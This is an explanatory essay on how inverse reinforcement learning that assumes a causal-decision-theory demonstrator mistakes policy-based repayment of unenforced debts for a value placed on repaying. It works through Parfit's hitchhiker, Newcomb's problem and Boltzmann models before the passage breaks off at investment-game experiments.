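# Errors in inverse reinforcement learning from assuming a causal-decision-theory demonstrator

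## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the person it observes?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent values from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a numerical score to states, acts or transitions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores as highly as possible. Writing a reward function is often hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a robot that uses camera images to push a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial one. People can often show what they want more easily than they can specify it, so IRL starts with behaviour supplied by a person or agent, called the demonstrator, and infers a reward function that would account for it.

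A carmaker that wants its cars to drive as its customers do can use a wrong theory of why the customers brake, as long as the cars brake at the right moments, but someone who wants to know what the customers care about needs a correct one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this distinction between imitating a person and learning the person's preferences. The errors described here arise in learning preferences.

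Someone might borrow money and later pay it back even though default would bring no legal, social or reputational penalty. She may value repaying for its own sake. Or she may value only money, but repay because lenders can tell who would repay, and being that sort of person is what gets her the loan. The usual IRL models allow only the first explanation.

### Markov decision processes, forwards and backwards

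IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of acts, and a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes act a in state s. It also has a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and act, so the description of the present state must include anything from the past that still matters.

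A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly with some randomness. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards, in which the second reward is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers which reward function would have led the demonstrator to follow the observed policy. To do this, it has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule for how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. Without such a model, behaviour carries no information about values. For example, a person who always loses at cards might want to lose, or might want to win but play badly.

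Even with a correct behavioural model, several reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and if every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal. Gleave and Toyer separate harmless ambiguities, such as scale, which never change the best policy, from ambiguities that do change it, perhaps only in states where the demonstrator has not been observed. Misspecification is a different problem, which arises when the behaviour was produced in a different way from the one the model assumes, and more data of the same kind may not fix it. Skalse and Abate think that some misspecification will always remain outside very narrow domains, because fully explaining how preferences lead to behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology.

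### Optimality and Boltzmann rationality

The simplest behavioural model says that the demonstrator always picks a best act. "Best" has an exact meaning here, which the optimal Q-function supplies:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ], with s′ drawn from τ(s, a).

Q∗ is the value of taking act a in the current state, which is the reward for that step plus the discounted rewards from acting as well as possible from then on. The definition is recursive, but Skalse and Abate note that exactly one function satisfies it. An optimal demonstrator gives positive probability only to acts with the highest Q∗ in the current state.

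Real people slip, and under strict optimality a single slip is an event of probability zero. Many IRL methods therefore assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of an act rises exponentially with its value:

The agent is assumed to choose act a in state s with probability P(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q∗(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all acts a′ open to the agent in s.

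More briefly, P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q∗(s, a)), where β sets how closely choice follows value. With two acts, the odds of one against the other are exp(β × the gap between their Q∗ values). If the gap is 1, the demonstrator takes the better act about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, about 95 per cent when β is 3, and close to 50 per cent when β is near zero. Because the odds depend only on the gap, adding the same amount to both values doesn't change them.

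Q∗ includes the reward of the coming transition and the rewards of whatever states come after it, but not how the agent got into state s. Adding the value of the whole past to the formula would change nothing, because the past is the same whichever act the agent now takes, so it cancels when the acts are compared.

An MDP also cannot represent a person who responds to what the agent *would* do in a later state that has not yet come about, because its transition function takes a state and an act as inputs, not a policy. It can still include other people who respond to what the agent does.

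Together, these assumptions amount to causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should judge each act only by what that act causes. An optimal demonstrator applies this rule perfectly, and a Boltzmann-rational one applies it noisily.

The designers of IRL probably assumed causal decision theory without weighing it against its rivals. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the usual picture in artificial intelligence as "dualistic": the agent affects the environment only through its acts, and the environment has no other information about the agent. This picture is accurate for chess or a video game. Where it holds, a policy that takes a best act in every state also has the highest expected return from the start, so choosing well act by act is equivalent to choosing the best policy at the outset. The choice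 between decision theories then makes no practical difference, so nobody has to consider it.

The assumption that the person follows causal decision theory starts to matter when someone else can predict what that person will do. Everitt and colleagues give everyday examples, including employers who predict whether an employee is trustworthy and spouses who predict whether a partner will be faithful. A lender who predicts whether a borrower will repay is in the same position. Everitt and colleagues add that the predictor need not do much better than chance when the stakes are high enough.

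### The word "causal" in "maximum causal entropy"

Skalse and Abate also count the behavioural model of maximum causal entropy IRL as standard, though its name is easy to misunderstand. The model assumes that the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the policy in each state the demonstrator passes through, where entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL when they wrote. The resulting policy resembles the Boltzmann policy, but with a "soft" Q-function in place of Q∗.

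The soft function also assigns more value to futures that leave many tolerable options open. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. Missing one connection would make the second route slower, so a traveller who knows she sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly prefer the direct train.

The word "causal" in maximum causal entropy comes from directed information theory, which respects the order of events, and is unrelated to causal decision theory. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey developed the principle in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* for cases in which information reaches the agent step by step. Causal entropy sums the uncertainty of each act given what the agent has seen so far, whereas ordinary conditional entropy measures that uncertainty given the entire sequence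 of states, including those that come after the act. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains the distinction in the same way, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses "causal" to rule out information about the future trajectory.

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of the causal entropy of the acts and the entropy of the environment's own transitions. A method that maximises this sum rewards the agent for seeking out environmental randomness, as though people liked risky acts because the outcomes are hard to predict. Maximising only the causal entropy avoids this. The two methods agree in a deterministic environment, where the transitions add no entropy.

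If a person's policy is "when the debt falls due, pay", her act depends on her present state and not on any future one. Her policy therefore has a well-defined causal entropy, so the word "causal" in "maximum causal entropy IRL" does not exclude her. The model does assume that a person chooses each act separately for its causal effects, but that assumption comes from the expected return, which it computes forwards through the same transition function as the other two models.

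### Parfit's hitchhiker

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) contains a standard philosophical case of unenforced repayment. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, where the only other driver around is a stranger. He cannot pay for a lift on the spot, so he promises a large reward once they reach his home. He is also "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies, and "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he will break the promise. The stranger can tell that he is lying, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

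Parfit argues that the traveller cannot decide, while stranded, to keep his word, even though deciding to would get him home. A person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do, and a traveller who is never self-denying knows that he will break his word when the time comes.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example with higher stakes. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride into the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Death is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, where dollars represent how much the agent cares about each outcome. In his 2016 wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky casts the driver as Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions. He notes that the driver has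 an ordinary motive, not wanting to pursue a debtor through the small claims court, which makes the case more useful than most puzzles of its kind.

Suppose the driver believed the agent, and the agent now stands safely in the city. Should she pay?

An agent who follows CDT keeps the money. The rescue is over and nothing she does at the cash machine can undo it, so paying would cause her to lose $1,000 and gain nothing. But she could work this out while still in the desert, so she cannot honestly say that she would pay. If she lies, the driver nearly always catches it and leaves her there.

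The main rival to CDT is evidential decision theory (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. EDT's reputation for cooperating with predictors comes from Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave behind a visible $1,000. A CDT agent takes the closed box and the $1,000, since the box is already full or empty. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is excellent evidence that it is full. One might expect an EDT agent to pay the driver for a similar reason.

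She does not. The formulas that Everitt and colleagues set side by side show why. Let s be a hidden fact about the world, such as what the predictor foresaw. Both theories work out the chance of an outcome e by averaging over the possible values of s:

- CDT: Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)
- EDT: Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

The two formulas differ only in whether they treat the act as evidence about s. In Newcomb's problem s is unknown, and the difference is worth nearly a million dollars. Once the agent is in the city, she knows what the driver decided, so P(s) and P(s | a) both equal 1 for what actually happened, and the two formulas give the same ranking. She would learn nothing from paying except that she is $1,000 poorer, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Like a CDT agent, an EDT agent can foresee her own refusal, so she also dies in the desert.

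An evidential agent at the cash machine gains no reason to pay by treating her entire future policy, rather than a single act, as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define this version of EDT, but it coincides with the act-by-act version whenever only one decision remains, as it does here. She would pay only if paying were good news about something still open, such as whether people who owe her money will repay it. So an IRL method that assumed an evidential demonstrator instead of a causal one would be no better able to explain why people pay.

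A traveller who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) does pay. She treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Other things besides her own actions can depend on that function. Two calculators give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other, and a driver with an accurate model of the traveller is, in effect, running her calculation ahead of time. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

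The agent's choice then depends on how she uses her observations. A CDT agent who sees the city becomes certain she is there and compares her acts from that point. An FDT agent treats "I am in the city" as an input to her decision function and asks what would follow from each output. If the function returned "refuse", the driver would have foreseen it and she would probably have died in the desert, whereas if it returned "pay", she would probably have got her ride. She therefore pays, even though the first prospect contradicts what she can see around her.

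Suppose that the driver errs 1 per cent of the time in either direction, and that every traveller claims she would pay. A traveller who would pay has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $10,990. One who would refuse has a 99 per cent chance of being found out and losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $990,000. The payer has the smaller expected loss whenever the driver's accuracy is above roughly 50.03 per cent. Q∗, computed at the cash machine for someone who cares only about money and survival, leaves out these expected losses and ranks paying $1,000 below keeping the money, however accurate the driver was.

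Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to the same action through slightly different reasoning. The agent works out that the best overall policy includes paying once she is in the city, and she follows that policy when she arrives. According to a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, FDT generalises Dai's theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which agents choose whole policies. When inferring values from behaviour, we can call any of these agents a policy chooser, meaning an agent that picks the best policy, taking into account how others respond to its having that policy, and then acts on it.

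Philosophers disagree about whether it is *rational* for a policy chooser to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent in the desert would gladly bind herself to pay if she could, and that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is rational to act, predictably, as though one had. On the self-interest theory that Parfit was examining, it is rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy but still irrational for him to pay, and Parfit saw no contradiction in that. The critical reply *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that taking both boxes is rational in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, even though the people who take one end up far richer. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that problem as equivalent to the hitchhiker. FDT's inventors also admit that nobody has a general method for working out which things in the world depend subjunctively on a given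 decision function.

IRL does not need this argument settled, because a behavioural model is a claim about how a demonstrator came to act, and people can pay because of reasoning that a philosopher would call mistaken. A harder problem for IRL is that Parfit's remedy for the traveller was to change his motives, and a motive to keep promises may just be a desire to keep them. If the traveller became trustworthy by acquiring that desire, then he does value paying, and a learner that infers this is correct.

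## How does repaying an unenforced debt come to look like a value for repaying?

Suppose Dana's car has broken down on a remote road, and she has no money with her. Of the things at stake, she cares only about money. She has no desire to keep promises and would feel no shame at breaking one, so a learner that infers from her behaviour that she values repaying is mistaken.

A driver stops for Dana, to whom a lift into town is worth V = $1,000, and she promises to pay him c = $100 when they arrive. Nobody can make her pay, nobody else will hear whether she did, and she will never meet the driver again. The driver judges people well but not perfectly. He gives her the lift with probability p if she would pay and with probability 1 − p if she would not.

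Dana's two policies are worth different amounts to her:

- Paying on arrival: p(V − c)
- Keeping the money: (1 − p)V

When p is 0.9, paying is worth 0.9 × $900 = $810 and keeping the money is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100. Paying is the better policy whenever p exceeds V/(2V − c), which is about 0.53 here. Dana is a policy chooser, so she settles on paying, gets the lift nine times in ten, and then hands over $100 in town.

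### What the learner compares

A learner that models Dana as choosing act by act evaluates her options from the state in which she has arrived and owes $100. She has already had the lift, so if the encounter ends with her decision, Q∗ is just the reward for the act, which is −$100 for paying and $0 for keeping the money. Dana pays, even though paying has the lower value.

The learner makes this error even if it sees the whole encounter and not just the end. Suppose it has data on a hundred such breakdowns, each starting at the roadside. Dana's promise leads to a lift in about ninety of them, so the learner sets the probability of a lift after a promise at 0.9. It then calculates that Dana would earn 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 by promising and keeping the money, which is more than the $810 she earns by paying.

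The true figure for someone who would keep the money is $100. The learner's figure is $800 too high because the learner varies what Dana does in town but holds fixed the driver's chance of helping her, which depends on what she would do in town. A more accurate estimate of that chance would not remove the error, because for any fixed chance q of a lift, promising and then keeping the money is worth qV, while promising and then paying is worth only q(V − c).

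So the learner has to find a reward function that makes paying worthwhile at the moment Dana pays.

### The size of the repayment bonus

Ng and Russell assumed an optimal demonstrator in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward function for Dana counts money dollar for dollar and adds a repayment bonus b for paying. Paying is then worth b − $100 and keeping the money $0, so paying is optimal if b is at least $100.

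Her payments set a minimum for the bonus but no maximum. Bonuses of $101 and $1 million both fit them. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the many rewards that fit, those that separate the demonstrator's acts from the alternatives by the widest margin. Applied to Dana's payment alone, this rule would raise the bonus to whatever limit the designer had set on the size of rewards.

The Boltzmann model gives a definite number, provided that Dana sometimes fails to pay. Suppose she intends to pay every time but forgets on 5 per cent of occasions, and that the driver's guess concerns her intention. The odds of her paying are then 19 to 1. In the model, those odds equal exp(β(b − c)), which gives

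b = c + ln(19)/β, where ln(19) is about 2.94.

The bonus is about $159 if β is 0.05 per dollar and about $394 if β is 0.01, even though the payments are the same. The second figure is higher because a lower β means a noisier chooser, who needs a larger incentive to pay so reliably.

The repayment rate alone cannot show which figure to use, because it determines only the product β(b − c), and many combinations of noise and bonus give the same product. A designer could estimate β from Dana's other choices about money, such as how often she buys the cheaper of two identical tins of soup, but that assumes she is as careful about debts as about soup. Only a repayment rate of exactly 50 per cent would make the inferred bonus independent of β, since the bonus would then have to equal $100.

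The maximum causal entropy model gives the same figures because its soft Q-function differs from Q∗ only in how it calculates future value, and there is none to calculate once Dana has paid or not paid. Its entropy weight α takes the place of 1/β, so the two bonuses correspond to α values of $20 and $100.

More observations make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. When β is 0.05, the Boltzmann model predicts that Dana pays about 0.7 per cent of the time without a bonus and 95 per cent with the $159 bonus, so a single payment multiplies the odds in favour of the bonus by about 142. When β is 0.01, the model without a bonus already predicts payment 27 per cent of the time. One payment then multiplies the odds in favour of the $394 bonus by only 3.5, but ten in a row multiply them by about 300,000. None of this evidence raises the probability of the true account, that Dana cares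 only about money and chose the better policy, because the learner's hypotheses don't include it.

### Debts of different sizes

A single bonus of $159 no longer explains Dana's choices when the debts vary, though it might seem a modest and believable addition to her values. If a driver asks for $300, a policy of paying is worth 0.9 × $700 = $630, compared with $100 for keeping the money. If he asks for $800, paying is worth $180. So Dana pays in both cases, except when she forgets, which we assume still happens 5 per cent of the time, whatever the amount.

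| Debt | Smallest bonus under optimality | Boltzmann bonus, β = 0.05 | Boltzmann bonus, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $159 | $394 |
| $300 | $300 | $359 | $594 |
| $800 | $800 | $859 | $1,094 |

The bonus needed to explain Dana's repayments rises by a dollar for each extra dollar of debt. With β at 0.05, a learner that kept the bonus at $159 would predict that she repays a $300 debt less than once in a thousand times. If it raised the bonus to $859 to fit the $800 debts, it would predict almost no defaults on $100 debts, though she defaults on one in twenty.

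The optimality model is easier to satisfy, since a single flat bonus of $800 makes all three payments optimal. But the bonus must still be at least as large as the largest debt Dana repays, so a larger payment later would require a larger bonus.

A Boltzmann learner can fit all three rows with a bonus for paying that equals the debt plus a constant. The net reward for paying is then the same for every debt, about $59 when β is 0.05 and $294 when β is 0.01. Under this inferred reward, giving money to a creditor costs Dana nothing, and she enjoys doing it. In fact, she minds losing $800 to a driver exactly as much as losing it down a drain.

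Dana's bargaining position limits what she will repay. Comparing her two policies shows that paying is better only when the debt is below V(2 − 1/p). For a $1,000 lift, the limit is about $889 if the driver is right 90 per cent of the time and about $333 if the driver is right 60 per cent of the time. An optimality learner that observed Dana paying up to the limit and refusing above it would take the limit as her bonus, and so would infer that she values honesty at $889 among perceptive drivers and $333 among less perceptive ones. Once she owes the money, neither the driver's perceptiveness nor the worth of the lift affects what paying would cause. A learner that judges acts by their effects therefore cannot use these facts to explain the change in the limit, and has to treat it as a change in her values.

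### A bonus for paying or a penalty for default

The learner could also explain the payments by a penalty for defaulting, subtracting b from the reward for keeping the money instead of adding b to the reward for paying. Paying is then worth −$100 and keeping the money is worth −b, so the gap is still b − $100. The penalty must again be at least $100 under the optimality model, and $159 or $394 under the Boltzmann model, because the odds depend only on the gap.

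The repayment bonus and the default penalty describe different people. The first takes pleasure in repaying, and the second would feel guilty if she didn't. A combination of $60 of pleasure and $99 of guilt gives the same repayment rate as $159 of either, but Dana feels neither pleasure nor guilt.

This is an instance of a general ambiguity, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes exactly for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. Even when the learner knows β and the demonstrator's full policy, the policy determines the reward function only up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The other is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an act without changing the act's expected reward. The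 proof uses the advantage function, which measures how much better an act is than following the policy from that state. Skalse and Abate give the same characterisation of when two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy.

If each record begins with Dana already in debt, potential shaping turns the bonus for paying into the penalty for keeping the money. The state of owing money gets a potential of b, and every other state gets a potential of zero. This subtracts b from the reward for each of her two acts, so paying drops from b − $100 to −$100, and keeping the money drops from $0 to −b.

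If the records also include Dana getting into debt, shaping adds γb to the reward for any step that leads into the debt, such as accepting the lift. A plain penalty has no such addition, so a plain bonus and a plain penalty can lead to different choices about taking on debts, even though they lead to the same payments. The learner can't tell them apart from payments alone, however many it observes.

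### Newcomb's problem and the missing option

So far the learner could add a new value to Dana's reward function. If the function can instead contain only money, multiplied by a weight w for how much she wants it, then paying is worth −100w and keeping the money is worth zero. Under the optimality model, Dana's payment therefore implies that w is zero or negative. Because the learner cannot represent a value for repaying, it concludes that she is indifferent to money or dislikes it.

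Newcomb's problem gives the same result with larger sums. A one-boxer takes only the closed box, and a two-boxer also takes the visible $1,000. Whatever amount x the closed box holds, the one-boxer receives x when she could have received x + $1,000. A learner that compares these two acts must again conclude that w is zero or negative. Under the Boltzmann model, the more consistently she takes one box, the more strongly she seems to dislike money. The two-boxer seems to want money, although a reliable predictor usually leaves her with $1,000 and the one-boxer with $1,000,000.

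The conclusion changes if the learner adds a third act, "do nothing", which leaves both boxes on the table. Someone who disliked money would choose it. Since the one-boxer prefers a box that may hold $1,000,000 to nothing, w can't be negative. Since she declines the extra $1,000, w can't be positive either. Under strict optimality the only weight left is zero, so the learner no longer infers the exact reverse of her values, but still wrongly concludes that she doesn't care about money at all.

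The Boltzmann model can do a little better. If the learner puts x at $1,000,000, the weight that makes one-boxing most probable is now positive, but so small that the extra $1,000 hardly affects the choice. Even with this weight, the model predicts one-boxing only about 50 per cent of the time. A designer could see that the model was wrong by comparing this prediction with a person who always takes one box. With only two acts, the designer would not see this mismatch, because a strongly negative weight predicts one-boxing almost perfectly.

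An inverse reinforcement learner interprets a choice by comparing it with what the person could have done instead, so an act nobody takes can change what the learner concludes. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about those alternatives. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

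Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in simulated grids containing patches of lava, where the true reward function penalised both lava and time. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the choice as though it came from another set. The robot then planned its own route using the reward it had learned. They measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse it did than a robot that knew the person's real options.

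Median regret was zero for every type of mismatch tested, so a wrong set of options often did no harm, but some cases were very bad. When the robot's set included all the person's real options but wrongly added the best route, regret averaged 0.23 and never exceeded 1.64. When the set also left out some of her real options, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, because the route she chose could then be the worst in the robot's set. In one such case, she had picked the less bad of two poor routes, and the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long journeys.

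The one-boxer is in the same position as that person. The learner calculates that she took the worse of two acts, so it updates towards the opposite of her values. Including "do nothing" as an option helps by giving the learner a worse act to compare hers with. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming a large set of options. They also caution that they mostly drew their option sets at random, which is not how people's real limitations arise, so their figures show what can happen but not how often.

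A larger set of options would help only partly with Dana. Suppose the learner adds "throw $100 away" to the acts open to her in town. She never does this, so a dislike of money no longer explains why she pays the driver. But paying still leaves her $100 worse off than keeping the money, so the learner still has to infer a repayment bonus to explain why she pays. A designer is less likely to question this bonus than a dislike of money, because it is more believable.

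The learner goes wrong by assuming that Dana could have had the lift at the usual odds and kept her $100, an outcome worth $900 on average, and that she turned this down. As a policy chooser, she never had that option. She could be someone who pays, which is worth $810, or someone who doesn't, which is worth $100. Adding more acts to the learner's list doesn't correct the error, because the imaginary option is still on it. A causal decision theorist would object that nothing prevents her from walking off with the $100, but the learner's task is to work out how Dana herself chose.

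### One case of a more general fault

Other kinds of misspecification produce the same sort of error without a predictor. One is ignoring the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Suppose a translator will earn an extra $500 if she delivers a text by Friday evening. She expects three days' work and starts on Wednesday, but the job takes five days and she loses the money. A learner that assumes she forecast the work correctly may infer that she likes missing deadlines, because she could have earned the $500 by starting on Monday.

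This comparison makes the problem with Dana look more ordinary, and it counts against treating decision theory as the main danger. If Newcomb-like situations are rare in the data, wrong assumptions about forecasting, attention and self-control may distort the learned values far more. The rarity of such situations is disputed, because people judge one another's trustworthiness all the time.

The translator's case is easier to repair, however. She had a false belief, and once the learner takes it into account, starting on Wednesday makes sense for someone who wants the $500. Similarly, once the learner knows that the shopper never noticed the cheaper peanuts, her choice is not evidence of a preference about packaging. Dana has no false beliefs and has overlooked nothing. Even if the learner knew everything she knows, including that the driver is right nine times in ten and bases his decision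 on what she would do, it would still compare −$100 with $0 and add a bonus for repaying, as long as it scored each act by its effects.

The learner would have to infer how Dana reasons as well as what she wants, which is harder than inferring her reward function alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this task for a demonstrator whose degree of rationality is unknown and showed that behaviour does not determine a unique pair of planning method and reward function. Unlike some familiar ambiguities of IRL, this one persists even if the learner observes the demonstrator in any number of environments.

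Dana's payments fit at least two such combinations. She could be choosing act by act and value repaying, or she could be choosing policies and value only money. A learner restricted to these two could tell them apart by observing her debts to drivers who guess at random, because a policy chooser who values only money would not pay them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when the learner does not restrict how the demonstrator might plan, so inferring Dana's values from her behaviour requires some assumption about how she makes decisions.

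## Do people repay because they value repaying?

The learner is wrong about Dana only because, in this example, she cares about nothing but money. Many real borrowers would feel bad about cheating someone who had helped them, so a repayment bonus describes those people correctly.

The importance of the learner's mistake about Dana therefore depends on why people pay debts that nobody can enforce. Members of LessWrong, an internet forum where people often debate decision theory, gave two opposing answers in a 2010 discussion, and economists have run experiments relevant to both.

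### Two explanations of one payment

The post that began the discussion, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, uses a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which the driver is a perfect predictor called Omega. Omega finds a traveller dying in the desert and rescues her only if it foresees that she will later pay it one cent from her bank account. The two never speak, so she makes no promise. She recovers and pays. The post's author compares two theories of why she does so:

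- **Theory 1a:** She values Omega's gain as well as her own, and would rather Omega had the cent than keep it.
- **Theory 1b:** She values only her own gain, but she has a decision rule of the kind that gets people through encounters like this one.

The author calls such an encounter a "Parfitian filter", because only people who would pay leave the desert alive. The author argues that natural selection filters parents in the same way. Genes that make parents neglectful tend to die out, so the parents alive today make great sacrifices for their children. They may value their children's welfare, or they may value only their own and have inherited a decision rule that favours children.

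The post claims that theories 1a and 1b are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same behaviour, and that 1b is better because it assumes less. Under both theories, the traveller must have a decision rule that passes the filter, since she would otherwise be dead. Theory 1a also assumes that she values a stranger's gain for its own sake, which the author thinks is unnecessary.

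That argument, if sound, would count heavily against standard IRL, which can only arrive at explanations like 1a, but it overlooks an assumption in 1b. The traveller's survival shows that something in her led her to pay. That could have been an unusual decision rule, or an ordinary one together with a value that made paying attractive. Theory 1b assumes that the filter selected for her decision rule, which is as much an extra assumption as 1a's claim about her values. Another reason to doubt the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a preference for simple explanations cannot by itself separate a person's values from her way of choosing.

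One commenter on the post preferred to assume that natural selection gave people a roughly ordinary decision theory and "then invested its fine tuning into adjusting our utility functions". In the commenter's version, the hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver, who is not omniscient, judges from her body language that she probably means it. The hitchhiker later pays because breaking a promise would bother her more than losing the money. On this view, selection has adjusted how badly people lie, how well they spot lies and how much they dislike breaking their word, so that average people do well in dealings with one another.

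The commenter concluded that all of morality is in the utility function, where "standard revealed-preference experiments" can measure it. In these experiments, economists infer what a person wants from what she chooses. IRL relies on the same inference, so if the commenter is right about people, a learner that infers a repayment bonus is right about them too.

The taste for sugar shows how selection can work through values. Sweet food helped our ancestors because it contained energy, but people usually eat dessert because they like the taste, and they may even choose a sweetener with no calories. The evolutionary explanation for this liking doesn't make it any less real. Similarly, people may have come to dislike breaking promises because others could tell who would break them, but they would still really dislike it.

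The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988), where he argued that emotions such as guilt help people make commitments. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating keeps her word even when she would gain by breaking it. Other people can partly recognise her honesty, so they offer her opportunities that they would not offer a cheat. She gets these benefits because she really does have the feeling. If Frank is right, Dana is an unusual borrower, because she has the same policy as an honest person but lacks the feelings that usually support it.

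The commenter's explanation, a dislike of breaking promises, works only if the payer made a promise, and Omega's traveller made none. The commenter avoided this problem by refusing to consider omniscient beings, but people also return favours without having promised to. Explaining those cases requires another value, such as gratitude, and the post's author was objecting to this habit of adding values one at a time. When others pressed the point, the commenter claimed only that the model was more useful and made better predictions, not that it was closer to reality. Such a model is enough for predicting repayments, but learning what borrowers value requires the true explanation.

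Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), which the post quotes, supports theory 1b. Drescher thinks that an act can serve a goal without causing it, as paying the driver serves the goal of being rescued. He suspects that natural selection favoured minds that respond to such links as readily as to causal ones. He argues that people who do not recognise such a link for what it is tend to feel that others simply deserve good treatment.

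If Drescher is right, asking people why they repay won't show whether they value repaying. A borrower could sincerely answer that the driver deserves his money even if she is moved by the link between being a payer and getting help. The post's author interprets some well-known interviews this way. Researchers told people a story about a forbidden act that had no harmful consequences, and many still insisted that the act was wrong but could not explain why. The author suggests they may have been responding to a benefit that the act does not cause. But people who simply object to the act would give the same answers.

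### Changing the driver

Theories 1a and 1b predict the same behaviour in the post's example, where a perfect predictor deals with one traveller once, but their predictions differ when the conditions of the loan change.

Suppose again that a lift is worth $1,000 and the driver wants $100. Ana values each dollar the driver receives at $1.20. Bea doesn't care about the driver's gain but dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing $150. Dana is the same as before. All three pay a perceptive driver they have promised to pay, but they behave differently in other cases.

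| Situation | Ana (values the driver's gain) | Bea (dislikes breaking promises) | Dana (policy chooser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promised, and the driver is right 90 per cent of the time | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| She promised, and the driver guesses at random | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| She made no promise, and the driver is right 90 per cent of the time | Pays | Keeps the money | Pays |
| She made no promise, and the driver's employer makes him pick everyone up | Pays | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |

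When the driver guesses at random, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 to Dana and a policy of keeping the money 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so she keeps it. Ana and Bea pay him because neither cares how he decided. They also differ in how much they would pay: Bea would refuse to pay $300, Dana would pay a perceptive driver up to about $889, and Ana would pay any amount. Theory 1a, taken literally, implies that Ana would also give her money to a driver who had refused to help her, so a believable version must have her care less about his gain as he gets richer.

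These differences depend on Dana working out a new policy for each driver. She might not be able to tell perceptive drivers from the rest, or might find it hard to switch her habits on and off. Suppose that half of all drivers are right 90 per cent of the time, half guess at random, and Dana must treat them alike. Drivers are then right 70 per cent of the time on average, so paying is worth 0.7 × $900 = $630 and keeping the money is worth 0.3 × $1,000 = $300. She therefore pays all of them, including those who guess. A policy chooser who applies one habit to every driver can thus behave much like someone who values repaying.

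### Returning money to a stranger

Economists study unenforced repayment with the investment game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. In this one-round game, a sender has $10 and can pass any part of it to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver then chooses how much to give back. In the original experiment, senders on average passed on $5.16 and got back $4.66. A receiver who cared only about money and judged each act by its effects would have given back nothing.

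Receivers may return money because they care about the sender, or because the sender trusted them. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. He used "positive reciprocity" to mean repaying a generous act with generosity, as opposed to being kind regardless of what the other person has done.

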